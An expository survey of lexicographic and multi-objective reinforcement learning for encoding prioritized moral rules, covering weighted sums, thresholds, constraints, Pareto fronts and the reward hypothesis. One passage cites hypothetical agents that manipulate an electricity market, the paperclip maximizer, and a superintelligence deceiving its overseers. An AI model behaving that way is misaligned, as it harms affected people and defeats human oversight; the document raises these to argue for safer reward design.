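# Lexicographic and multi-objective reinforcement learning as encodings of prioritized moral rules

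## Rewards, moral rules and priority orders

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single number with several, one for each of the designer's objectives. Lexicographic reinforcement learning also puts those objectives in strict order of priority, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties.

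Some moral rules seem to call for a priority order. Few people weigh a ban on injuring bystanders against delivery times. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) uses Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics as its example. The laws can conflict, and some matter categorically more than others. In general, there is no straightforward way to write a single reward that never gives the agent an incentive to put a lesser law first.

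*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) separates norms, which an agent either follows or breaks, from the wider field of ethics, where compromise is often the aim. The paper criticizes AJAR, Alcaraz's earlier framework in which artificial "judges" score the agent's conduct, because it merges their scores with the task reward into one number. This is tolerable for values that allow compromise, but it turns an obligation into a preference that can be traded off.

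### Rewards, returns and policies

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A delivery robot's state might be its location and the parcels on board, an action might be turning into a particular street, and the reward might be 1 for each parcel it delivers. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

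A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that tells the agent how to act in each state, possibly at random. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the return is their sum, usually with a discount on later ones:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. In tasks that are sure to end, a designer can set $\gamma = 1$ and add up the rewards.

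Since chance affects the stream, agents compare policies by expected return. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-value is the return to expect from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\textstyle\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

An agent that knows the Q-values of an optimal policy can act optimally without further planning by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Many learning algorithms therefore estimate Q-values, either in a table or with a parametrized model such as a neural network (function approximation).

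With a single reward, any two policies can be compared, because one has a higher value or they are equal. But this also makes every loss equivalent to some gain. If hitting a pedestrian has a reward of −100 and delivering a parcel has a reward of 1, then one hundred deliveries exactly offset one collision.

### From a rule to a vector reward

The simplest way to give a rule to a learning agent is a violation signal, a reward of -1 when the agent breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. For a speed limit of 50 km/h, the agent receives -1 at every step at which the car goes faster. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) automates the construction of the signal for more complicated cases. A program translates the rule book and the facts of the current state into a logical theory, and a theorem prover checks whether that theory forbids the action. If it does,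 the agent receives a fixed penalty. Logic is useful here when rules interact. A car may not proceed at a red light, but it may turn right there if that is safe, so the signal has to reflect that turning right counts as proceeding and that, say, moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

The size of the penalty does not affect which policies violate the rules least. Changing the penalty from -1 to -50 multiplies every policy's violation total by 50 without changing their order, which is why Neufeld uses -1. The size matters only when someone adds the penalty to the task reward.

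Keeping the rule and task rewards separate gives a vector reward $(R_{\text{rule}}, R_{\text{task}})$. The MDP becomes a multi-objective MDP, whose returns, values and Q-values are also vectors. Alcaraz describes a learner of this kind, which keeps one table of expected task reward and another of expected violations.

Without discounting, the rule component's expected return is minus the expected number of violations, or minus the probability of a violation if only one can occur. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives the second form from axioms about preference. An unsafe outcome has utility $(-1, 0)$, a safe one has utility $(0, u)$, and an unsafe event ends the sequence. With discounting, the return no longer equals the expected number or probability of violations. At a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a collision a hundred steps ahead weighs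 about a third as much as a collision now. That may be reasonable for parcel deliveries, but it is an odd way to treat injuries. Skalse and colleagues give each objective its own discount rate, so a designer can discount the task without discounting the rule.

### A delivery robot under one rule

Suppose a delivery robot must not run into pedestrians and has three routes. Route A never breaks the rule but takes so long that it is worth only 2. Route B breaks the rule with probability 0.01 and is worth 10. Route C goes through a crowded square, breaks the rule with probability 0.2 and is worth 30. As vectors, with the rule first, the routes are $(0, 2)$, $(-0.01, 10)$ and $(-0.2, 30)$.

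Scalarization turns such a vector into one number, most often a weighted sum, which multiplies each component by a positive weight and adds the results. If the task has weight 1 and the rule has weight $w$, a route's score is its value minus $w$ times its probability of breaking the rule.

| Route | Probability of violation | Value | Score at $w=100$ | Score at $w=500$ | Score at $w=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
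| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| B | 0.01 | 10 | 9 | **5** | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 30 | **10** | -70 | -170 |

At a weight of 100 the robot drives through the crowded square, at 500 it accepts the one-in-a-hundred risk, and at 1000 it takes the slow route. The weight works as an exchange rate between collision risk and task value. At 500, each percentage point of risk offsets 5 units of task value, and the designer cannot tell from the rule "do not run into pedestrians" whether 5 is the right number. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) write in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that engineers usually find such numbers by training an agent, looking at its behaviour and adjusting the reward until the result seems acceptable. They call the process semi-blind, partly because outcomes need not change in proportion to weights. The robot's behaviour, for example,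 stays the same over long ranges of the weight and then changes abruptly.

A lexicographic order uses no weights and ranks two vectors by the first component in which they differ. Route A wins because 0 is greater than -0.01, so the robot never compares the task values 2 and 10. Raising route C's value to 30 million would not change the result. A fourth route with a violation probability of 0 and a task value of 5 would tie with A on the rule and win on the task. Neufeld covers this case by calling a policy "ethical" if no policy does better on violations, and "ethical-optimal" if it also has the highest task value among the ethical policies.

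With these numbers, a weight of 1000 gives the same answer as the strict order. But if route B were worth 13, it would score 3 and beat route A. The weight needed to keep the order depends on the rewards in the task.

The comparison applies to whole returns, not to single-step rewards. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) stress this in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* for every way of combining objectives other than a weighted sum. For example, a robot breaks no rule by turning into a quiet side street, but the street may lead only to the crowded square.

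Without weights or an order, vectors give only a partial ranking of policies. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Routes A, B and C all lie on it, because the routes with higher value are less safe. A route with a violation probability of 0.05 and a value of 8 would not lie on it, since B is both safer and more valuable.

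Weighted sums can reach only the part of the Pareto front that Hayes and colleagues call the convex hull. For example, a route with a violation probability of 0.1 and a value of 12 is safer than C and more valuable than B, so it lies on the front. But it outscores B only at weights below about 22 and C only at weights above 180, so no weight selects it.

### Thresholds, tolerances and constraints

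Under the strict order, the robot gives up 8 units of value to remove a risk of one in a hundred, and it would do the same to remove a risk of one in a billion. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, call a lexicographic order too rigid when it forbids accepting a minimal risk in exchange for a large cost reduction. Designers loosen the order by attaching a number to the higher objective, and that number can mean different things.

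A threshold is a fixed level above which further improvement does not count. If $\tau$ is the threshold for an objective, the comparison uses $\min(V, \tau)$ in place of the value $V$, so that all policies that reach the threshold tie. A tolerance, or slack, is measured from the best attainable value: a policy $\pi$ still counts as tied if

$$\max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi} \le \delta$$

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, use a journey to explain the difference between a threshold, "I need to get there in 30 minutes", and a tolerance, "I need to get there at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". If the fastest trip takes 20 minutes, the threshold allows 30 minutes and the tolerance allows 24. If a traffic jam raises the fastest trip to 40 minutes, the traveller can't meet the threshold and takes the fastest road, while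 the tolerance now allows 48 minutes. Setting a threshold therefore requires knowing in advance what level is reasonable, while a tolerance can be set without that knowledge, but the level it permits changes with the circumstances.

Wray and colleagues, who added slack to lexicographic MDPs, also let the order of objectives and the slack depend on the state. Their example is a car that can drive itself on some roads. When the driver is tired, using those roads comes first, with no slack. When the driver is rested, travel time comes first, perhaps with some slack so that the car can use more of those roads.

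A constraint is a limit that a policy must respect in order to be allowed at all. A constrained MDP asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within a limit $b$:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le b$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected return from rewards and $J_c$ is the expected return from costs, such as a cost of +1 for each violation. The formula does not specify how costs add up over time. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) uses discounted sums but notes that many safety tasks limit the undiscounted sum over one episode. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the long-run average cost per step and allows several costs, each with its own bound.

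Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, point out that too tight a constraint leaves no permissible policy, whereas a lexicographic problem, under mild assumptions, always has a solution. Skalse and colleagues make the related point that a lexicographic learner does not need to know in advance how much safety its environment allows.

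The delivery robot example shows how the devices can lead to different choices. Suppose the robot must choose one route, and roadworks may close route A. The table gives its choice when the permitted probability of a violation is 0.005 or 0.195, with that number used as a constraint, as a threshold, or as a tolerance above the lowest attainable probability.

| Device | 0.005, all routes open | 0.005, A closed | 0.195, all routes open | 0.195, A closed |
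|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | A | no route allowed | B | B |
| Threshold | A | B | B | B |
| Tolerance | A | B | B | C |

With the tight number and route A closed, the robot has no permissible route under the constraint, while under both the threshold and the tolerance it takes the safer of the two remaining routes. With the loose number, the tolerance gives the strangest result, because closing route A raises the lowest attainable risk from 0 to 0.01, which raises the limit to 0.205, so route C becomes acceptable although it is no safer than before.

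If the robot may choose at random, an optimal policy uses all the tolerance it has on a higher-priority cost, as long as doing so reduces a lower-priority one. Miura and colleagues give an example with two paths to a goal, the first with costs $(0, 1)$ and the second with costs $(1, 0)$. Under a strict order, the robot always takes the first path. With a tolerance of 0.3 on the first cost, the best policy takes the second path with probability 0.3, which lowers the expected second cost from 1 to 0.7.

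Shakerinava and colleagues compare a penalty, a constraint and a strict lexicographic order on a path-planning problem in which the shortest way to a target crosses an unsafe region. The lexicographic solution goes around this region. The penalty method, which adds a weighted risk to the path length, cuts through it, as does a constraint with a limit above zero. A constraint with a limit of exactly zero gives the same solution as the lexicographic order. The researchers concede that lexicographic objectives suit only settings where nothing may be traded off, and that such settings may be less common in practice.

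What does a designer lose by turning a ranking of moral rules into a single number? How much computation do the alternatives require, how much benefit do they give up, and how faithfully do they represent the rules?

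## The case for vector rewards

Since 2018, Peter Vamplew of Federation University Australia and various co-authors have argued that an ethical agent needs to keep its objectives separate. *Human-Aligned Artificial Intelligence Is a Multiobjective Problem* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2018) starts from the frameworks proposed for constraining machines, including utilitarian ethics, duty-based ethics, law and engineering safety. These frameworks differ on what makes an action acceptable, but all of them require an agent to weigh several factors. A utilitarian has to consider benefits and harms to many people. Duties can conflict, for example when honesty would hurt someone. A safe machine has to do its job and also avoid damaging the things around it.

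A designer can write each moral framework as a utility function, which assigns numbers to actions or outcomes. This works even for duties, which concern the act itself more than its consequences. If lying is wrong, for example, a lie scores -1000 regardless of what follows, so an agent with no other reward has no reason to lie.

A fixed penalty for lying can stop working when the designer adds it to a task reward. Suppose a sales agent can earn a $50 commission only by lying, and the penalty for lying is 1000. If the task reward is in dollars, the lie scores 50 - 1000 = -950 and the agent stays honest. If the task reward is in cents, the lie scores 5000 - 1000 = 4000 and the agent lies, even though only the unit has changed.

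The 2018 paper argues that adjusting the weights won't always fix this, because in some problems no weights make the behaviour people want the best one.

### A care robot with five options

The paper's example is a care robot that has to balance compliance (the patient follows the treatment) against autonomy (the patient decides). Its five possible actions range from overriding the patient to giving up on the treatment, with three compromises in between. The scores and descriptions in the table are illustrative. The last three columns give the weighted sum when compliance has a weight of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 and autonomy has the remaining weight.

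| Action | Compliance | Autonomy | Sum at 0.4 | Sum at 0.5 | Sum at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override the patient | 10 | 0 | 4 | **5** | **6** |
| Press the patient hard | 6 | 2 | 3.6 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Explain and ask again | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Remind the patient once | 2 | 6 | 4.4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Give up on the treatment | 0 | 10 | **6** | **5** | 4 |

All five actions lie on the Pareto front, but a weighted sum of compliance and autonomy never selects any of the three compromises. If compliance weighs more than half, the robot overrides the patient, and if it weighs less than half, the robot gives up. At exactly one half, the two extremes tie and still score higher than the compromises. On a graph with compliance on one axis and autonomy on the other, the compromises lie below the straight line between the extremes, so the front is concave there. Whatever the weights, at least one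 extreme therefore scores higher than each compromise.

A threshold does select the compromises. Suppose the robot must choose the action with the highest compliance among those with an autonomy score of at least 4. Three actions qualify, and the robot chooses to explain and ask again. With a threshold of 2 it presses the patient hard, and with a threshold of 6 it reminds the patient once. The threshold doesn't need to be exact, because any value above 2 and up to 4 gives the same result as 4. This rule is a lexicographic order that puts autonomy first, with a threshold on it.

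The example counts against weighted sums, but not against every way of reducing two scores to one. If the robot's score for an action were the smaller of its two numbers, explaining would score 4, pressing and reminding would each score 2, and the extremes would score 0. A designer could give the robot this number as its reward.

Scoring a vector reward by its smaller component stops working when rewards arrive over time. Rewards of $(0,3)$ and then $(3,0)$ add up to $(3,3)$, whose smaller component is 3. But the smaller component of each separate reward is 0, so an agent that adds up these scores gets 0. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) explains that standard learning algorithms rely on the return being a sum of rewards, and that a scoring function that is not a weighted sum generally breaks this property. The algorithm then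 needs the separate totals, even if the designer ultimately combines them into a single number.

The 2018 paper also objects on moral grounds to adding objectives together, because a common scale treats moral factors, such as a patient's right to refuse, like economic ones. Hayes and colleagues make a similar point and add that a single number does little to explain a decision afterwards. In their example, a robot's owner asks why it broke a vase instead of swerving. An agent with one value function can only report that swerving would have scored 3.451 less. An agent with separate objectives could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the probability of running into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then dispute the estimate or decide that the dog was in no real danger.

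The objection is weaker than it looks if it is to tradeoffs in general. With a threshold of 4 on autonomy, the care robot gives up 2 points of compliance to gain 2 points of autonomy, compared with pressing the patient hard. The designer made that tradeoff by choosing the threshold. A vector reward lets the people affected see the tradeoff and argue about it. Hayes and colleagues add that engineers who write a scalar reward are guessing at the preferences of others, such as a government that manages a reservoir, and should not have to make that decision.

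### The dispute over "reward is enough"

*Reward Is Enough* (David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, 2021) proposed that maximizing a reward is enough to produce all the abilities associated with intelligence, and that a single number can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replied with a defence of vector rewards that goes beyond the care robot example.

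Vamplew and colleagues argue that some preferences, such as a lexicographic order, cannot be expressed as a scalar at all. This is the part of the dispute closest to the ranking of moral rules, but they give it only one sentence and a citation. They spend more time on preferences that change.

An agent that receives only a total reward can't tell how much of it came from safety and how much from speed. If its owner later decides that safety matters more, it has to learn again from new rewards. An agent that receives the components separately can learn what would be best under other goals while it follows its current one, and then switch almost immediately. In a later paper, Vamplew and colleagues describe such an agent, which Harland and colleagues built in 2023. It learns a set of Pareto-optimal policies and watches how a user reacts to its actions. If the user seems displeased, it apologizes,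 updates its model of the user's preferences and picks another policy.

This is a good reason to record rewards separately but not to rank them, because the agent could switch between weighted sums just as easily. A designer who wants a rule to hold whatever the user prefers may even see this flexibility as a risk.

The reply's other main argument is about safety. Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually start a pebble-collecting corporation. Vamplew and colleagues note that this closely resembles the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all resources to make paperclips. In their more ordinary example, software that trades locally produced electricity for households might learn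 to manipulate the market or submit bluff bids, because its reward doesn't penalize either.

Adding a component for market manipulation would help, but somebody has to think of it first. A vector reward protects only what its components cover, whether by design or by chance. Vamplew and colleagues address part of this problem by proposing that agents recognize unfamiliar tradeoffs. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If there is time, the system should ask a responsible human or shut down safely. If there isn't, it has to act and report what it did, so that people can review the decision and change the objectives or the tradeoffs between them. They concede that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers and that having several objectives would not guarantee control over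 it. They argue from examples and earlier results, and report no experiment in which a vector reward prevented unsafe behaviour that a scalar reward produced.

### Tossing a coin over the patient

A mathematical objection to the argument from the concave front is that it assumes the robot must pick one of the five actions. If the robot may choose at random, it can override the patient with probability 0.5 and give up with probability 0.5. Its average scores are then $(5,5)$, which is better on both objectives than the $(4,4)$ it gets from explaining. Random choices between the extremes also beat the other two compromises: overriding with probability 0.7 gives $(7,3)$, against $(6,2)$ for pressing hard, and overriding with probability 0.3 gives $(3,7)$, against $(2,6)$ for a single reminder. Once the robot can randomize, the three compromises are no longer on the Pareto front.

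*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) proves the general result for problems with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards. It considers policies that may randomize but depend only on the current state. The set of average returns these policies can attain is convex, meaning that any point on a straight line between two attainable points is also attainable. The front therefore has no inward bends, and every point on it is optimal under some choice of weights. Lu, Herman and Yu note that researchers had believed the opposite for more than a decade.

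The other side already knew part of this reply. Roijers and colleagues, with Vamplew as second author, had explained that an agent can get any weighted average of several deterministic policies' expected returns by picking one of the policies at random. They credit the idea to a 2009 paper by Vamplew and others. They concluded that a designer needs the whole Pareto front only when policies must be deterministic and the objectives may be combined nonlinearly. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) likewise shows that changing the weights on the objectives finds all the Pareto-optimal policies, up to ties, if and only if the agent may randomize.

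Even a reachable average can be hard to reach. In the care robot example, every weight except 0.5 leads to one of the extremes. At 0.5 the extremes tie, and so do all the random choices between them, so the weights don't determine whether the robot overrides one patient in ten or nine in ten. Lu and colleagues find that, in general, almost all weights lead to deterministic policies at the corners of the front, although almost all the points on the front need random ones. The exact weights that allow a random policy are useless in practice, because a tiny error moves the agent to a corner. To fix this, they add a term to the reward that favours spreading probability over several actions, which makes the agent settle on a particular mixture.

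This would solve the problem for a robot that divides its time between two kinds of delivery. With the care robot, it would only make the coin toss more reliable. Each patient would still be either overridden or left untreated, and none would receive the average of $(5,5)$. Explaining and asking again gives every patient some value on both objectives. Roijers and colleagues remark that deciding a patient's treatment by flipping a coin may be inappropriate or even unethical, and Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would object. They also mention a dam whose policy includes some chance of opening the gates and draining the whole reservoir, which could flood the town downstream even if the policy did well on everything else.

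The concave-front argument holds only if the agent must not randomize or if people care about what happens in each case, not just the average. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the argument against single-number rewards for language models without mentioning this condition.

### Average outcomes and single cases

Thresholds do not always rule out the coin toss. Suppose the designer requires an average autonomy score of at least 4 and then maximizes average compliance. The robot can override 60% of patients and give up on the other 40%, for averages of $(6,4)$. This meets the threshold and achieves higher compliance than explaining, which gets $(4,4)$. Under the same rule, the robot would choose the compromise of explaining if it had to pick a single action.

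The trouble comes from the order of two operations. Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the vector return of one episode, here the treatment of one patient, and let $u$ be the function that turns such a vector into a verdict. A designer can apply $u$ to the average return, or apply it to each episode and then take the average:

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

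Researchers call the left-hand quantity the scalarized expected return and the right-hand one the expected scalarized return. Suppose $u$ equals the compliance score if autonomy is at least 4, and 0 otherwise. Explaining gets 4 on both measures. The 60/40 policy gets 6 when $u$ is applied to its averages, but 0 when $u$ is applied to each patient, because the patients it overrides have no autonomy and the others get no treatment.

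Roijers and colleagues give a numerical example in which utility is the product of two objectives. One action leads to a stream of rewards of either $(3,0)$ or $(0,3)$, with equal probability, and another always leads to $(1,1)$. If utility is calculated from average rewards, the risky action is better, because it averages 1.5 on each objective. If utility is calculated separately for each episode, the safe action is better, because the risky action always gets 0 on one objective, which makes the product 0.

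With a weighted sum the two measures always agree, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. A weighted sum therefore gives the same score to a coin toss with an average of $(5,5)$ and an action that gives every patient exactly $(5,5)$. A lexicographic order that compares average returns also ranks these two options equally.

Hayes and colleagues use the example of a commuter to explain how to choose between the measures. If the employer is flexible, the commuter can be late on some days as long as they are usually on time, so the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, every journey has to be on time. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives a medical example, in which a patient choosing between a better cure and fewer side effects cares about their own result,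 not the average over all patients.

When a moral rule protects particular people, the designer has to apply it to each episode before averaging, because a patient gains nothing if the robot overrides them but leaves someone else alone. Each episode also has to cover the right unit, here a single patient. If one episode is a round of twenty patients, the robot can again make up for overriding one by leaving another alone. Some moral aims concern totals or averages, such as a limit on a factory's yearly emissions, and for these it is correct to average before applying the rule.

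An absolute ban on violations avoids the problem if the agent is able to respect it. If that component has one violation signal and no positive rewards, its average is 0 only if the probability of a violation is 0, so no episode can make up for another. The two measures differ when the designer tolerates some violations, or when the rule requires a sufficient amount of something, as the threshold on autonomy does.

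Judging each episode separately also removes the reason to randomize. If the robot picks one of two policies at random at the start, its average utility lies between theirs, so it can't do better than the better policy. The designer can then look for a deterministic policy, but its choices may have to depend on the rewards already collected as well as the present situation. Roijers and colleagues describe an agent whose utility is the smaller of two totals and which must choose between a reward of $(4,4)$ and one of $(0,5)$. If it has collected $(3,3)$, it should take $(4,4)$, which gives $(7,7)$. If it has collected $(5,0)$, it should take $(0,5)$, which gives $(5,5)$ instead of $(9,4)$.

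Moral rules often need a nonlinear utility applied to the whole episode, which standard algorithms struggle to optimize. These algorithms find the best action from the present state and the rewards still to come, and Hayes and colleagues show that this calculation is no longer valid under such a utility. One solution is to add the rewards collected so far to the state. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, by Peng, Tian and Fain, derives a version of the standard calculation that accounts for both time and accumulated reward. However, this enlarges the state space, and the agent must still receive reward signals once it is in use, as the title of *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) states. For a moral rule, this means that something has to keep detecting violations.

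*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) notes that most published algorithms optimize the utility of average returns or use a weighted sum. It also notes that the concave parts of the Pareto front are worth finding when the user has a nonlinear utility, wants a deterministic policy and cares about the outcome of each episode. The care robot meets all three conditions.

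### Designed tradeoffs or a strict ranking

Supporters of vector rewards want to keep the components separate, but most don't want to rank them strictly. Hayes and colleagues recommend the utility-based approach, in which the designer finds out what is known about the users' preferences and whether random policies are acceptable before deciding what kind of solution to look for and which algorithm to use. A lexicographic order is one of many possible preferences.

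In their 2024 paper on pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve people with differing values, Vamplew and colleagues concentrate on tradeoffs that people can adjust and on fairness between them. If every person affected has a utility $v_i$, one of the functions they discuss sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight:

$$\sum_i w_i\, v_i^{\uparrow}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots$$

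With weights of 0.8 on the lower utility and 0.2 on the higher, utilities of 2 and 8 score 3.2, while utilities of 4 and 5 score 4.2, although the first pair has the larger total. The function favours the worst-off person, but a large enough gain to someone else can still make up for their loss. The paper also warns that most algorithms are efficient only with a few objectives, usually two to four in published work, while a reward based on one well-known psychological theory of human values would need ten.

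*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a vector reward to keep ethical tradeoffs explicit and sets minimum levels for virtues. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each human value its own reward component and learns the components from people's preferences, so the priorities also come from people.

Some researchers support strict rankings. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes an approach in which each reward component stands for an ethical value, including a "value of achievement" for the agent's own task. The values are completely ordered, so the rewards are ordered lexicographically. Bao and colleagues would use strict rankings for only some conflicts. They object that in a weighted sum a high score on one dimension can hide a serious violation on another, and they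 call for hard lexicographic constraints on matters such as safety, legality and privacy. These constraints would act as a gate, and the system would handle other conflicts by other means, such as asking the user for missing information or presenting several positions.

They gave 91 prompts involving value conflict, disagreement or missing information to four language models, and judged that only 13.7% of the 364 responses dealt properly with the difficulty, or 27.2% counting partial successes. These results may show that current training handles such cases badly, but can't show that a strict ranking would do better than a well-designed tradeoff, because the study didn't compare training methods.

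## Whether one number can represent a strict priority

A designer who wants some rules to outrank everything else might still hope to encode the ranking in one well-chosen reward, since the delivery robot obeyed its rule when the weight was 1000. Whether a single number can always do this depends on what the designer prefers when outcomes are uncertain, a subject that mathematicians and economists worked out in the 1940s and 1950s.

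### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Reward Is Enough*, which Sutton later co-wrote, distinguishes this from its own hypothesis about the abilities an agent develops while pursuing any one goal. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might become intelligent even if no reward could express some other goal. A goal that no scalar reward can express would therefore refute Sutton's hypothesis but not the paper's.

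Silver and colleagues treat the scalar case as the general one. They list multi-objective learning among the special problems that researchers formulate separately, and argue that a solution to a special problem seldom generalizes, while a solution to the general problem also covers the special ones. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the vector case is the general one, because a scalar reward is a vector with one component, so a method that handles vectors also handles scalars, but not the reverse. This is correct, but it matters only if some goals need more than one component.

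*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly which goals a scalar reward can express. It defines a goal as a preference ranking of histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of lotteries (probability distributions over histories). The ranking may belong to the agent or to its designer, and for a moral rule the designer's ranking is the relevant one. The paper proves that a reward can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

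Suppose a delivery can end with the parcel on time, late or lost. Completeness requires the designer to compare every pair of lotteries over these outcomes. The designer must prefer a late parcel to a lost one, prefer the lost one, or find them equally bad, and cannot call them incomparable. This is a real restriction in ethics. Bowling and colleagues mention the view that virtues such as justice and mercy are incomparable. A lexicographic order does not avoid the restriction, because it is complete too.

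Transitivity requires that someone who prefers on time to late, and late to lost, also prefers on time to lost. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which contains a computer-checked proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, gives the usual reason for this requirement. A person whose preferences run in a circle would accept a series of trades, each of which looks like an improvement, and end up worse off.

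The independence axiom requires a preference between two outcomes to hold when each is mixed with the same third outcome in the same proportion. For example, if two coins have the same chance of landing heads, tails on either could mean a lost parcel, while heads means the parcel arrives on time with the first coin and late with the second. Anyone who prefers on time to late must then prefer the first coin, however rarely it lands heads. The Allais paradox, a well-known set of choices between gambles, suggests that people do not always choose this way. Bowling and colleagues answer that the axioms apply to how someone states a goal, not to behaviour in pursuit of it.

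Continuity requires that if on time is better than late and late is better than lost, some gamble between on time and lost is exactly as good as late, perhaps one with a 60% chance of on time and a 40% chance of lost.

These break-even points determine the utilities. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the chance of the best outcome at which the gamble breaks even, so a late parcel has a utility of 0.6. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies the four axioms if and only if it orders lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

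This utility belongs to a whole history. A designer could pay the agent the increase in utility at every step, but the payment might then depend on everything that had happened before. The fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, removes this dependence. In its simplest form, two histories are equally likely, one extra event will come before one of them, and the designer must not care which. The general form allows the event to shrink the difference between what follows by a factor $\gamma(t)$. If all five axioms hold, then

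$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ put in front of it. This is the familiar discounted return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Researchers still build on this foundation. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives its reward and discount from the same four axioms and a consistency condition, but applies the axioms only to chance in the environment and not to the agent's own random choices.

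Bowling and colleagues describe their result as neither confirming nor refuting Sutton's hypothesis. Critics often object that one number cannot capture safety, punctuality and energy use together. Bowling and colleagues reply that any goal that needs several numbers must violate at least one of their axioms. A strict priority violates the continuity axiom.

### Why a lexicographic order does not fit on a line

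A single number can fail to represent a strict priority even without weighted sums or probability. Let each option be a point $(x, y)$ in a square, where $x$ is its safety and $y$ is its task value, both between 0 and 1. Options are ranked by safety first, then by task value. Suppose a function $f$ assigned every point a real number that preserved this ranking.

All the points with the same safety $x$ form a vertical line. The top of the line is better than the bottom, so $f(x,0) < f(x,1)$, and these two values are the ends of an interval. On any line further to the right, with safety $x' > x$, even the bottom point is better than the top of the first line. So $f(x,1) < f(x',0)$, and the two intervals do not overlap. Every interval contains a rational number, and intervals that do not overlap contain different ones, so there must be at least as many rational numbers as vertical lines. But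 the rational numbers can be put in a numbered list, and the vertical lines cannot, because there is one for every real number between 0 and 1. So $f$ does not exist.

As Shakerinava and colleagues point out, a square and a line have equally many points, so their points can be paired one-to-one. However, no such pairing preserves the lexicographic order of the square.

The proof needs a continuum of safety levels. If the first component were a whole number of collisions and the task value always lay between 0 and 0.9, the task value minus the number of collisions would preserve the order. The delivery robot has only three routes, but the proof still applies if it can choose among them at random. Taking route A 95% of the time and route C 5% of the time carries the same risk as route B, 0.01, but has a value of 3.4 instead of 10. Every level of risk between 0 and 0.2 similarly allows a range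 of values, and each range needs its own interval.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a more general result about Markov rewards, which depend only on the present state and action. Such a reward can reproduce a multi-objective ranking of all policies only if that ranking orders them by a weighted sum of the separate returns. A lexicographic ranking does not do this if at least two of its rewards distinguish between policies and are neither equivalent to each other nor exact opposites. Outside a few degenerate cases, a Markov reward also cannot reproduce a ranking by the lowest of the returns or a ranking with a constraint.

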